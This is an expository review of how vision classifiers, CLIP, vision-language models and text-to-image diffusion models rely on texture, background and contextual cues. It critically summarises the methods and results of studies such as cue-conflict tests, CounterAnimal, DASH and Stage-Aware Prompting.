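The full title of the 2018 paper adds that increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness. Training on repainted images alone lowered the accuracy of the network's first answer on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised it from 76.1% to 76.7%, but that network also trained for longer, so the gain may not have come from shape bias. The evidence on robustness is stronger. Training on both kinds of image reduced a standard measure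 of error on corrupted photographs from 76.7 to 69.3, although the network had seen none of those corruptions in training.

Hermann and colleagues asked whether convolutional networks have a built-in difficulty with shape. They trained networks on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with either the shape or the texture as the correct answer. One set consisted of large letters (the shape) made of small copies of other letters (the texture), so that the two cues were equally complex. Both AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letters at least as accurately as the small ones. Networks trained on ImageNet must therefore follow texture mostly because of that training.

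One cause turned out to be a routine training step. Engineers usually train on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. A crop of that size from a picture of a cat will often contain fur but seldom the whole outline, so texture predicts the label in more of the training images than shape does. When Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on central crops instead, its shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%. They then returned to random crops and added other changes to the training images one at a time, keeping each change when they made the next:

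| Training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colours distorted | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur added | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise added | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Changes applied more often | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
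| Three times as long | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the number of shape answers more than triples, so the higher ratio reflects a real change in what the network recognises. The network still gives neither the shape nor the texture answer for 38% of the images. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of the ImageNet classes rose from 22.4% to 30.5%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by more than five percentage points.

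Other changes had less effect on shape bias. Replacing the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with a form of attention, the operation that transformers use, lowered it from 23.2% to 20.2%. A network trained without labels by a method called SimCLR reached 37.0%, but one trained with labels on similarly altered images reached 40.4%, so the alterations probably explain most of SimCLR's advantage.

Among 16 architectures trained with the same settings, those with higher shape bias tended to have higher ImageNet accuracy, the opposite of the trend in the table. Kim and colleagues also found both trends. A network's shape bias is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy unless one also knows what produced the bias.

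### Shape in the inner layers

A network that classifies a cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant may still hold information about the cat's shape. Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, recorded their internal activity on cue-conflict images, and trained a linear classifier to recover either the shape or the texture from that activity. Chance accuracy was 6.25%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the classifier recovered the shape in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%. Near the end of ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture.

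Accuracy for shape then fell in the final stages of both networks. In ResNet-50 it fell at the step that averages each feature over all positions, which discards much of the information about how the parts fit together. This resembles the Waterbirds result, in which networks that classified images by background still held enough information to identify the bird. However, the linear classifier was trained on cue-conflict images, so its accuracy shows that the shape information is present but doesn't show that the network uses it to label photographs.

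Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, found that networks learn most of the shape information they encode in the first few epochs, and store it mostly in the last few layers. More recent networks also encode shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested whether a linear classifier trained on a transformer's internal activity to separate objects from their backgrounds still works when random textures replace the original ones. It did for most of the models, so their separation of object from background can't depend on familiar textures.

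### The case against a texture bias

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original conclusion. They object that the texture pictures also contain colours and pieces of shape, such as parts of chairs in a "chair" texture. Style transfer also spreads the texture across the whole frame, including the background. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

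A control experiment by Geirhos and colleagues somewhat supports the point about the background. When they filled silhouettes with texture and left the background white, the networks' texture bias was weaker.

Burgert and colleagues also argue that a network does not necessarily depend on the cue it follows when shape and texture conflict. Suppose a cat's shape adds 4 to the "cat" score and its fur adds 5, while the best other class scores 3. The network can recognise the cat from either cue alone. If the fur is replaced with elephant skin that adds 5 to the "elephant" score, the network answers "elephant". A cue-conflict test would then give the network a shape bias of zero, even though it can recognise the cat without texture.

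They therefore removed one cue at a time, using 50 photographs from each of the 16 classes. Cutting a picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the squares disrupts the overall shape, and a 6-by-6 grid disrupts smaller parts as well. A filter that smooths surfaces but tries to preserve edges weakens the texture, and converting the picture to grey removes the colour. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons. Each figure below is the accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

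| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

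Burgert and colleagues conclude that older networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training reduces this reliance. But networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

The comparison between columns is weaker than it looks because the treatments aren't equally strong. By the paper's measurements, the 6-by-6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape signal, while the smoothing filter leaves about 52% of the texture signal. A network could lose more accuracy from the shuffle simply because the shuffle removes more of the signal it targets. The shuffle also creates false edges. Each square is about 37 pixels wide, so only about one in 50 of the 33-pixel patches that a BagNet uses would avoid a seam. Even a network that doesn't use overall shape might therefore do badly.

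The same texture smoothing reduces people's accuracy by 2% and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20%. This network therefore depends on texture much more than people do, even if it also depends on local shape.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) compares the effects of removing shape and texture at matching levels of damage, measured by how much each distortion reduces the separation between categories. All five ImageNet convolutional networks in the study lost more accuracy when texture was removed than when shape was removed, the reverse of the 2025 result. However, the study removes texture with Gaussian blur, which also softens contours. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, such a blur left 66% of the shape signal, compared with 80% for their smoothing filter, so some of the lost accuracy may be due to the loss of shape.

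Kim and colleagues avoid both conflict and partial removal by showing each cue separately. They collected 300 images for each of 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten by texture, such as brain coral, and processed them to isolate that cue. To score a network, they rank all its labels for each image and average the reciprocal of the correct label's rank:

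$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct answer scores 1 divided by its rank, so a correct second answer counts 1/2. Dividing the texture sensitivity by the sum of the texture and shape sensitivities gives a texture preference of 0.49 for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But the researchers chose classes and images so that both cues would be easy to recognise, which makes a result near one half less surprising. A network that recognises both cues equally well in isolation could also still follow the texture when the cues conflict.

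Reporting sensitivity to shape and to texture separately settles some confusing results. On cue-conflict images, shape preference rose more in networks trained to resist small adversarial alterations than in networks trained specifically to use shape, but the separate scores showed no improvement in recognising either cue.

The experiments are consistent with a narrower claim than either paper's title makes. Older ImageNet networks usually classify by texture when a single texture fills the image and conflicts with an object's contours, but they also use shape, especially the shape of small parts. Whether they rely more on texture or shape in ordinary photographs depends on how much of each the test removes.

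### Language and the choice of cue

CLIP, which learned from captions rather than a fixed list of labels, came closest to people in Burgert and colleagues' tests. Kim and colleagues tested three models from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and found a clear preference in only one of them on the cue-conflict images, but a preference for shape in all three on their own images. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language guidance during training also moves networks from texture towards shape. It tests this on a modified version of TinyImageNet, a small data set, so its figures can't be compared directly with the original ones.

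Training a network to model images as well as label them can have a similar effect. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tests networks that mix the two aims in different proportions. Before labelling an image, these networks can adjust it towards images to which they assign higher probability. At low settings of the mixing parameter, the adjustments moved images towards the texture class, and at higher settings they strengthened the shape bias. A classifier made entirely from an image generator has reached a shape bias of 99%.

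Vision-language models, which connect an image network to a large language model, let a user ask for shape or texture. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) showed the cue-conflict images to several such models and asked which of the 16 classes best described each image. With this neutral question, the models' shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above that of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet but below that of people. Asking for a short caption gave similar results.

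In vision-language models, the language model affects whether the answer follows shape or texture. Gavrikov and colleagues found that the models' shape bias ranged from 9.5 points below to 7.4 points above that of their own image networks. The image network passes on information about both cues, but in the three models whose probabilities they examined, the language model usually gave nearly all the probability to one. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, one of the three, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases.

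Gavrikov and colleagues then changed the question, for example by asking for the primary shape. They also had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, using the resulting accuracy and shape bias as feedback. Prompts could lower the shape bias to 49% or raise it to 72%, with little change in accuracy. Asking for texture usually changed the answers more than asking for shape, since the models already tended to answer by shape. Using a larger language model didn't make the answers easier to steer.

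The program searched for prompts on the same images that the researchers used to measure the result, so the range may be narrower on new images. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently. Even the most effective prompts did not make a model ignore shape. People also still relied on shape when Geirhos and colleagues told them to answer by texture, though their shape bias fell from 96% to about 70%.

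## Background cues in models trained on images with captions

In tests of shape and texture, CLIP's answers were closer to people's than ImageNet classifiers' answers were, but those tests don't show whether CLIP depends less on backgrounds. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images, hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet has. A set that large probably includes most animals in unusual places as well as usual ones, though most of its polar bears are probably still on snow.

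### How matching captions rewards the background

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the score $s_{ij}$ measures how closely the list for image $i$ points in the same direction as the list for caption $j$. At each training step, the program takes a batch of $n$ images with their captions, scores every image against every caption, and changes the weights to lower the loss

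$$L = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first term is small when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second is small when a caption matches its own image better than the other images. $\tau$ controls how much small differences in score matter. To use CLIP as a classifier, a user writes a prompt for each label (e.g. "A photo of a polar bear.") and picks the label whose prompt scores highest. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples.

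Suppose a batch contains a polar bear on snow with the caption "a polar bear", and the other captions are about a bicycle, a birthday cake and a harbour. The snow alone is enough to match the picture to its caption. Relying on it raises the loss only if the batch also has another picture with snow, such as an arctic fox on snow. If the caption is "a polar bear on the snow", detecting the snow directly lowers the loss because the caption names it. Such captions could also train the text network to represent polar bears and snow separately, so that snow in the picture matches only the word "snow". But that requires enough captions that mention one without the other.

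Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, analysed a simplified version of this training with linear networks, a simpler loss, and one number each for the object and the background. The object's signal has an average strength of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sigma_o$. The background's has an average strength of $\mu_b$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, and it agrees with the object with probability $p$. They prove that when $p$ is close to 1 and the background signal is strong enough, the error rate on images whose background contradicts the object is at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and

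$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_o^2+2-2\mu_b p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_o^2)^2\sigma_o^2+(2\mu_b p-1)^2\sigma_b^2}}$$

With $\sigma_o = 1$, $\sigma_b = 0.5$, $p$ close to 1 and a background signal twice as strong as the object's, $\kappa$ is −0.4 and the error rate is at least about 66%. The theorem assumes a strong and reliable background cue, which could mislead an ordinary classifier too. It therefore shows that training a model to match images with captions doesn't prevent the problem, but it doesn't show that this training makes the problem worse.

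Wang and colleagues also tested whether naming the background in captions helps. They fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of nine kinds of object, with a background colour that matched the class 80% of the time. Some captions named only the object, and others also named the colour. Neither kind of caption made CLIP more robust to new pairings of object and colour than ordinary fine-tuning on labels did.

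### Whether web-scale data removed the dependence

Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds in Waterbirds before CLIP existed, so they didn't choose them to make CLIP fail. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP classified 88.3% of waterbirds correctly on water but only 70.1% on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. Since land made waterbirds harder to classify and landbirds easier, the difference can't come from land just being more cluttered. CLIP wasn't trained on Waterbirds for this test, so it probably learned to associate birds with backgrounds from the web.

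To build a test called CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues collected 300 to 800 recent photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings. They removed unclear photos, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and classified the photos with a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. For each animal, the "easy" group contained photos with the background on which the model was most accurate, and the "hard" group contained photos with the background on which it was least accurate. They kept only animals for which accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds, which left 45 animals, 7,174 easy photos and 5,926 hard ones.

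Wang and colleagues describe the easy backgrounds as common and the hard ones as less common but plausible. However, they selected both by CLIP's accuracy, not by how often each background appears in the training data. The CLIP model they used to select them recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass. For vultures, the figures were 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees. Over the whole set, the model's accuracy was 67.1% on the easy backgrounds and 37.0% on the hard ones.

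They found smaller drops in all the other CLIP models they tested, and concluded that ImageNet classifiers are more robust to these backgrounds than CLIP models are. With the ViT-B/32 architecture, accuracy dropped by 30.2 points for the CLIP model used to select the photos, 23.5 points for OpenAI's CLIP and 15.5 points for a classifier trained on ImageNet.

This comparison favours ImageNet classifiers. If a CLIP model does badly on some photos by chance, selecting by its errors puts those photos in the hard group and exaggerates its drop. Even when other CLIP models are tested, the selection targets cues that CLIP learns rather than cues that ImageNet classifiers learn. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier benchmarks, which researchers had built around the weaknesses of ImageNet classifiers and on which CLIP did well. ImageNet classifiers also train on the exact classes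 in the test, whereas CLIP has only a prompt for each class name.

The difference is also smaller when the models are about equally accurate on the easy photos:

| Model | Training data | Accuracy on easy photos | Drop on hard photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's captions | 73.1% | 16.5 points |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet labels | 73.4% | 17.3 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp captions | 80.4% | 16.1 points |
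| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 15.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's captions | 85.4% | 15.1 points |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 10.0 points |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp captions | 89.3% | 9.4 points |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 7.7 points |

In these pairs, CLIP ranges from slightly better than the ImageNet classifier to about five points worse. On a different test, *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to spurious cues than linear classifiers were. That test included 50 cues that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in ImageNet classifiers, so it may favour CLIP in the way CounterAnimal favours ImageNet classifiers. CLIP did much worse when a prompt was ambiguous ("crane" can be a bird or a machine) or when the picture contained writing.

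More training data alone did little to reduce the drop on CounterAnimal. A CLIP ViT-B/16 had a drop of 20.9 points when trained on LAION-400M and 20.0 points when trained on LAION-2B, which is roughly five times larger. The drop was 14.4 points with DFN-2B, which is similar in size to LAION-2B but more strictly filtered. Larger networks also had smaller drops.

### How much of the drop comes from the background

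A flamingo photographed against the sky is usually flying, while one on water is usually standing. The two groups of photos can therefore differ in pose as well as background. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models on CounterAnimal with a method that isolates the object. For two strong models, the gap between the groups stayed almost the same, at around 10% and 6%, so reliance on backgrounds can't fully explain it.

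Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to identify the cause of each error. They divide the picture into clusters of patches with similar features, such as the water or the bird, and prevent CLIP from using one cluster at a time. The importance of cluster $k$ is the fall in the score for a label:

$$\Delta s_k = s - s_k$$

They combine these values into a heat map for CLIP's predicted label and compare it with an outline of the object. If the map mostly overlaps the background, they count the error as background-driven. On CounterAnimal, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy photos and 46.6% of the hard ones, but only 6.2% and 7.3% of those errors were background-driven. That is about 2.0% of all easy photos and 3.4% of all hard ones, so these errors explain only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Most of the errors were confusions between similar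 animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

This method misses errors that occur because the usual background is absent. Suppose a polar bear's appearance adds 4 to the "polar bear" score and 5 to the "brown bear" score, while snow adds 2 to "polar bear". CLIP then answers "polar bear" on snow, by 6 to 5, and "brown bear" on grass, by 5 to 4. The heat map for "brown bear" covers the animal, so the method counts the error as a confusion between similar species, although snow would have prevented it. The background may therefore contribute much more than 1.4 points to the gap.

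Agarwal and colleagues also made a test set called COVAR, using an image-editing model to put the objects in photographs from 33 ImageNet classes into 20 new settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average. It barely changed for chimpanzees and warplanes but fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels (birds that live along streams). Some of the average drop may come from the editing, as the editing model could have altered the objects despite instructions to leave them intact.

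The study's most direct evidence of a background cue comes from sorting CLIP's answers by setting. For images set on railway tracks, CLIP most often predicted "locomotive", "bullet train" and "freight car". Bullet trains and freight cars are not among the 33 classes, so those two labels were always wrong. Every class appeared in every setting, so the classes in the test can't explain why these labels were so common on tracks. Agarwal and colleagues think CLIP's training images often show tracks and trains together. This is likely, but their evidence is CLIP's answers rather than the training data.

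Shrinking the object by extending the scene around it made CLIP rely more on the background. CLIP had recognised an elephant beside railway tracks, but it labelled the extended image "freight car". The share of errors driven by the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9% for OpenAI's ViT-B/16, and was between 28% and 51% across the 18 models tested. A small object gives less evidence about its class, so even a classifier that weighed the evidence correctly would rely more on the background.

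### Actions on the wrong background

Actions are a harder test because the setting often helps identify the action. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky (2025) used videos that combine a person from one video with the background from another, such as someone eating ice cream on a basketball court. CLIP accepts only single images, so they gave it the middle frame of each video and had it choose from 400 action names.

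CLIP predicted the person's action in 4.32% of the videos and the action associated with the background in 15.07%. In the remaining 80.6%, it predicted neither. Random guessing would match each action 0.25% of the time, so CLIP was using some information from the person. But when it predicted one of the two actions, it predicted the one associated with the background about 78% of the time.

The background only partly explains the low accuracy on the person's action. A still frame shows no movement, which makes some actions hard to identify in any setting. CLIP was also only 5.75% accurate on unaltered videos of people miming actions without the usual surroundings. "Background" here means everything except the person, so it can include objects that define the action. When the background came from "cutting pineapple", CLIP gave that answer 70% of the time, presumably because the picture still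 contained a pineapple.

The effect varied widely with the setting. With the background of "presenting weather forecast", CLIP gave that answer for 89.1% of the videos and named the person's action for 3.6%. The background of "playing clarinet" never led it to answer "playing clarinet", which makes sense because people play clarinets in many kinds of places.

Zhou and colleagues then reduced the choice to five answers: the person's action, the background's action and three random ones. CLIP chose the person's action 29.3% of the time and the background's 53.7%. InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model that accepts several frames, chose them 40.3% and 48.8% of the time. The much larger InternVL3-78B chose the person's action more often (45.7%) but still chose the background's 48.4% of the time. Giving InternVL3 more frames improved both results, which is consistent with movement helping to identify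 the action.

Telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person also reduced answers that matched the background, by 4.75 points. The best of 20 prompts written by another model reduced them by 9.85 points.

### Reporting objects that are not there

If a model that answers questions about pictures has learned to associate an object with its usual setting, it may answer "yes" when asked whether the object is present, even if the picture shows only the setting. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) searched billions of web images for such errors.

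For each of 380 objects, a language model wrote 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object without containing it. The researchers used these in two ways. One was to search for matching photographs directly. The other was to start from the descriptions and adjust the input $C$ of an image generator to minimise

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{"Yes"}\mid q(C)) - \log\bigl(1-p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object}\mid q(C))\bigr)$$

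Here $q(C)$ is the generated image. The first term pushes it towards an image in which the model predicts the object is present, and the second keeps an object detector from finding the object. The researchers used these images to search for similar real photographs. They kept photographs in which the model, but not the detector, wrongly identified the object, then looked for more like them to check that the errors weren't isolated.

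Across three models, the search found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 groups. PaliGemma, one of the three, wrongly detected a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) in empty mountain valleys and a cello in pictures of sheet music. The total also includes errors with no obvious connection to an object's usual setting. For example, PaliGemma detected leopards in pictures of beads, perhaps because beads sold as "leopard beads" have a pattern similar to the animal's coat.

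Augustin and colleagues checked a sample of PaliGemma's images by hand and found the object in 5.2% of them, with another 7.8% unclear. When they tested the images on models that had not been used to select them, the rate of false "yes" answers ranged from 11% for Llama 3.2-VL to 60% for a model with a CLIP image encoder. The rate also depended on the language model. For the photographs found for PaliGemma by searching with the descriptions, LLaVA-NeXT gave false "yes" answers to 49% when it used the Vicuna language model, but to only 26% when it used Llama with the same image encoder. Part of this difference came from the Vicuna version's general tendency to answer "yes", since it also recognised more of the objects that were present.

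The researchers turned the hardest images into a benchmark, DASH-B, with 1,341 photographs that don't contain the object the models are asked about. GPT-4o mini correctly answered "no" for 76.7% of them and PaliGemma 2 for 40.9%. The researchers selected photographs for which two other models had already wrongly answered "yes", so these figures don't estimate how often the models report absent objects in ordinary use.

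SpurLens tests the effect of context more directly by comparing a model's accuracy on photographs with and without a suspected cue. SpuriVerse, a benchmark from NeurIPS 2025, combines this kind of comparison with a search for real errors. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues describe giving GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and collecting its 11,225 wrong answers. GPT-4o proposed a spurious cue for 1,717 of these answers, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these proposals. One example is judging that it's raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visible.

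For each of the 194 questions, the researchers generated ten pictures with the cue and ten without it. They kept a question if at least one of three models was at least 30 percentage points less accurate with the cue, which left 124. With ten pictures in each set, three fewer correct answers were enough to keep a question, and chance will sometimes produce that difference. Many of the cues are prominent or associated objects rather than backgrounds.

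None of the 15 models the researchers tested scored above 35% on the original 124 questions, while random guessing would score 40.7%. Scoring below chance makes sense here because they selected questions with a tempting wrong answer. On the generated pictures with the cue, o4-mini scored 50.5% and o3 scored 50.3%, but both scored above 83% on ordinary questions from the same sources. That gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions, so comparing generated pictures with and without the cue for the same question is cleaner. Both o4-mini and o3 date from spring 2025 and are among the newest models in any of these studies, so none of the results describe models released in 2026.

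Asking the models to identify misleading cues before answering raised GPT-4o's score on the original questions from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Llama 3.2-11B, trained on generated pictures for some of the cues, improved from 41.6% to 80.0% on original questions about other cues, but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had used shortcuts to reach some of its correct answers. It may also have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid the answer that the most obvious cue suggests. That answer is wrong in the training examples, so avoiding it works well there but badly on ordinary questions.

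Models that write captions can make similar errors. *Symbal* presents a method for finding mistakes that recur in machine-written captions whenever a particular visual feature appears. For example, if a captioning model mentioned a cello whenever an image contained sheet music, any model trained on those captions would learn to match sheet music with the word "cello", even if the two did not tend to appear together in the original photographs.

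## Why text-to-image models fail on objects in unusual settings

A text-to-image model prompted with "a duck" almost always includes water in the picture, and one prompted with "a polar bear" includes snow. Both examples come from *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues, 2025). Like the grey skies behind the tanks, the snow becomes an error only when the user asks for a different setting, such as a desert.

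### Backgrounds nobody asked for

Huberman and colleagues don't report how often ducks come with water, but *Decomposed evaluations of geographic disparities in text-to-image models* (Sureddy, Padalia and colleagues, 2024) measures what a model adds to images of everyday objects in different parts of the world. The researchers gave a widely used diffusion model prompts such as "bag in Europe" and compared the results with GeoDE, a collection of photographs of everyday objects from six regions. A program outlined the object in every image, and a vision transformer then produced one list of numbers describing the object and another describing the background. They call the method Decomposed-DIG, for Decomposed Indicators of Disparities in Image Generation.

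Each list of numbers is a point in a space. The method draws a sphere around each real photograph's point, with a radius that reaches the third-nearest other real photograph. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere, and it approximates realism. Coverage is the share of real photographs whose sphere contains at least one generated image, and it approximates variety. A model that generated the same realistic dirt road behind every African car would have high precision and low coverage.

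Averaged over the regions, precision was 0.617 for objects and 0.481 for backgrounds. Average coverage was about the same for both, but the disparities between regions were about 1.7 times as large for backgrounds. Background coverage for Southeast Asia was twice that for Africa, while object coverage for the best region was only 1.2 times that for the worst. The model often generated rural dirt scenes for Africa and rarely included paved streets or buildings. For Europe, it tended to generate large, old stone buildings. The objects were also stereotyped, with more than 90% of the generated African cars dirty and rusty.

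Generated images of cooking pots "in Europe" often showed them outdoors against a brick wall, although the real photographs showed them indoors. The words "in Europe" may work as an instruction to show Europe. When Sureddy and colleagues wrote "European bag" instead of "bag in Europe", background coverage for the worst region rose from 0.278 to 0.423, and average background precision fell by only 3%. So the model could draw more varied backgrounds than it did for "bag in Europe". The study doesn't show where the stereotypes came from. Web captions may mention Africa mostly beside rural scenes, or classifier-free guidance may have exaggerated a milder tendency.

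### When the prompt conflicts with an association

Huberman and colleagues define concept A as contextually contradicting concept B if the model associates A with a third concept, C, that conflicts with B.

The main example is the prompt "A butterfly is in a bee's hive". A butterfly can enter a hive, and a human illustrator could easily draw one there. But the model associates butterflies with flowers, and the inside of a hive has no flowers, so it usually draws a butterfly on a flower instead. Because the user never mentioned flowers, they may not realise that the prompt contains a conflict.

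No picture could satisfy a direct contradiction, such as a girl who smiles and frowns at the same time. Children crying at Disneyland are only a contextual contradiction, because crying conflicts with the happiness that the model associates with the place. The associated concept doesn't have to be a background. A dragon blowing water conflicts with fire, and a bear doing a handstand conflicts with the poses in which bears usually appear.

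Whether a prompt is a contextual contradiction depends, by definition, on what a particular model has learned. The same prompt can be a contradiction for one model but not for another, so the only way to be sure is to test the model.

### How a word affects more than its own object

A diffusion model takes in the prompt through an operation called cross-attention. At each step, every location $q$ in the developing picture gives each word $k$ a weight,

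$$a_{qk} = \frac{e^{u_q\cdot v_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_q\cdot v_j}}$$

where $u_q$ is a list of numbers computed from the picture at that location and $v_k$ is a list computed from the word. The location then receives a mixture of information from all the words in proportion to these weights. An attention map shows the weights for a single word across the whole picture.

In a picture made from "a howling wolf", the map for "howling" was bright over the wolf's mouth and also over the moon, which the prompt doesn't mention. The map for "dragon" covered flames. In a picture made from "a woman writing with a dart", "writing" and "dart" both had high weights around the hand, but those for "writing" were higher, and the woman held a pen. Huberman and colleagues conclude that the stronger association had suppressed the weaker one.

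This is suggestive, but the maps have the same weakness as heat maps of classifiers. They show which word the model associated with a location, but not what it would have drawn there without that word. The model could have drawn the moon because of "wolf" and only afterwards associated it with "howling". To settle this, one could generate many pairs of wolf pictures, each pair from the same starting noise, with "howling" in only one of the two prompts, and compare how often the moon appears.

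### Why the early steps decide the setting

Generation runs from coarse to fine because large areas remain detectable under noise that hides small details. For example, at some early step each value in the grid might be a tenth of its value in the finished picture plus noise with a standard deviation of about 1. If a bright sky and a dark sky differ by 1 unit in the finished picture, they differ by only 0.1 at this step, which is almost impossible to detect in a single cell of the grid. But averaging over a sky that covers 1,024 cells divides the noise by 32, to about 0.03, a third of the difference. The network can therefore distinguish day from night at this step, but not a wolf's ear from a dog's.

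The network's guess at the noise also implies a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Huberman and colleagues looked at these implied pictures while the model generated an image for the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday". Even the early ones showed a night scene with a moon. The later steps never changed the scene to day, although the word "midday" stayed in the prompt throughout.

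A simplified calculation shows why a prompt for a wolf and a bat at midday might not produce a daytime scene. Suppose "midday" adds 3 to the log-odds of a daytime scene, and the wolf and the bat together subtract 4. The total is −1, or a 27% chance of day, so some starting noise would still lead to a daytime picture. But once the sky starts to come out dark, the partial picture is also evidence of night. If that subtracts another 5, the chance of day drops to about 0.2%. The network processes the dark sky it has drawn as it would process one in a noisy training photograph.

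The researchers then changed the prompt during generation. For the early steps, they replaced the wolf with a dog and the bat with a bird, neither of which is associated with night. Once the image had a daytime layout, they switched back to the original prompt. The scene stayed bright, the dog became a wolf and the bird became a bat. A dog has roughly the same outline as a wolf, and the bird was already in the air where the bat would go. When they replaced the bat with a rat instead of a bird, the early layout had nothing flying in it, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat's wings.

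This is better evidence than the attention maps, because the researchers changed something and observed the effect. It also shows that the model can draw a wolf and a bat in daylight. When it is given the full prompt from the start, it sets the scene at night before it draws the details that should appear in daylight. Similarly, many of the Waterbirds classifiers could recognise the bird, but the background had more influence on their predictions.

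### Changing the prompt in stages

In Stage-Aware Prompting, the method Huberman and colleagues built on this experiment, GPT-4o chooses the substitutes. It receives 20 worked examples, explains the conflict in the prompt, writes up to three prompts, and specifies the steps at which to switch between them. The image model needs no further training.

Its instructions give the rough timing for each part of a picture. Out of 50 steps, the layout and main colours form in steps 0 to 2, the shape, pose and position of objects in steps 3 to 6, their identity and material in steps 7 to 10, and fine details after that. The setting can therefore be fixed in the first few steps. For a lion doing a handstand, the model works on a man doing a handstand for four steps, then a man in a lion costume for two, and then the lion for the remaining 44.

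Some objects have no good substitute, so one worked example, "a polar bear in a desert", begins with an empty desert and adds the bear at step 2. Adding the object later is risky because the empty layout leaves little room for it. For example, a snowman added to a desert at step 5 came out small.

The researchers tested the method on three sets of prompts. Whoops! is an existing collection of 500 prompts that defy common sense, and Whoops-Hard contains 100 difficult ones from it. ContraBench has 40 new prompts, which ChatGPT proposed from the definition of a contextual contradiction and people then filtered. GPT-4o scored each image from 1 to 5 for how well it showed the meaning of the prompt, ignoring flaws in the drawing. The researchers averaged the scores over three images per prompt and multiplied them by 20, giving a scale from 20 to 100.

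| Model | Whoops! | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX.1 dev, staged prompts | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
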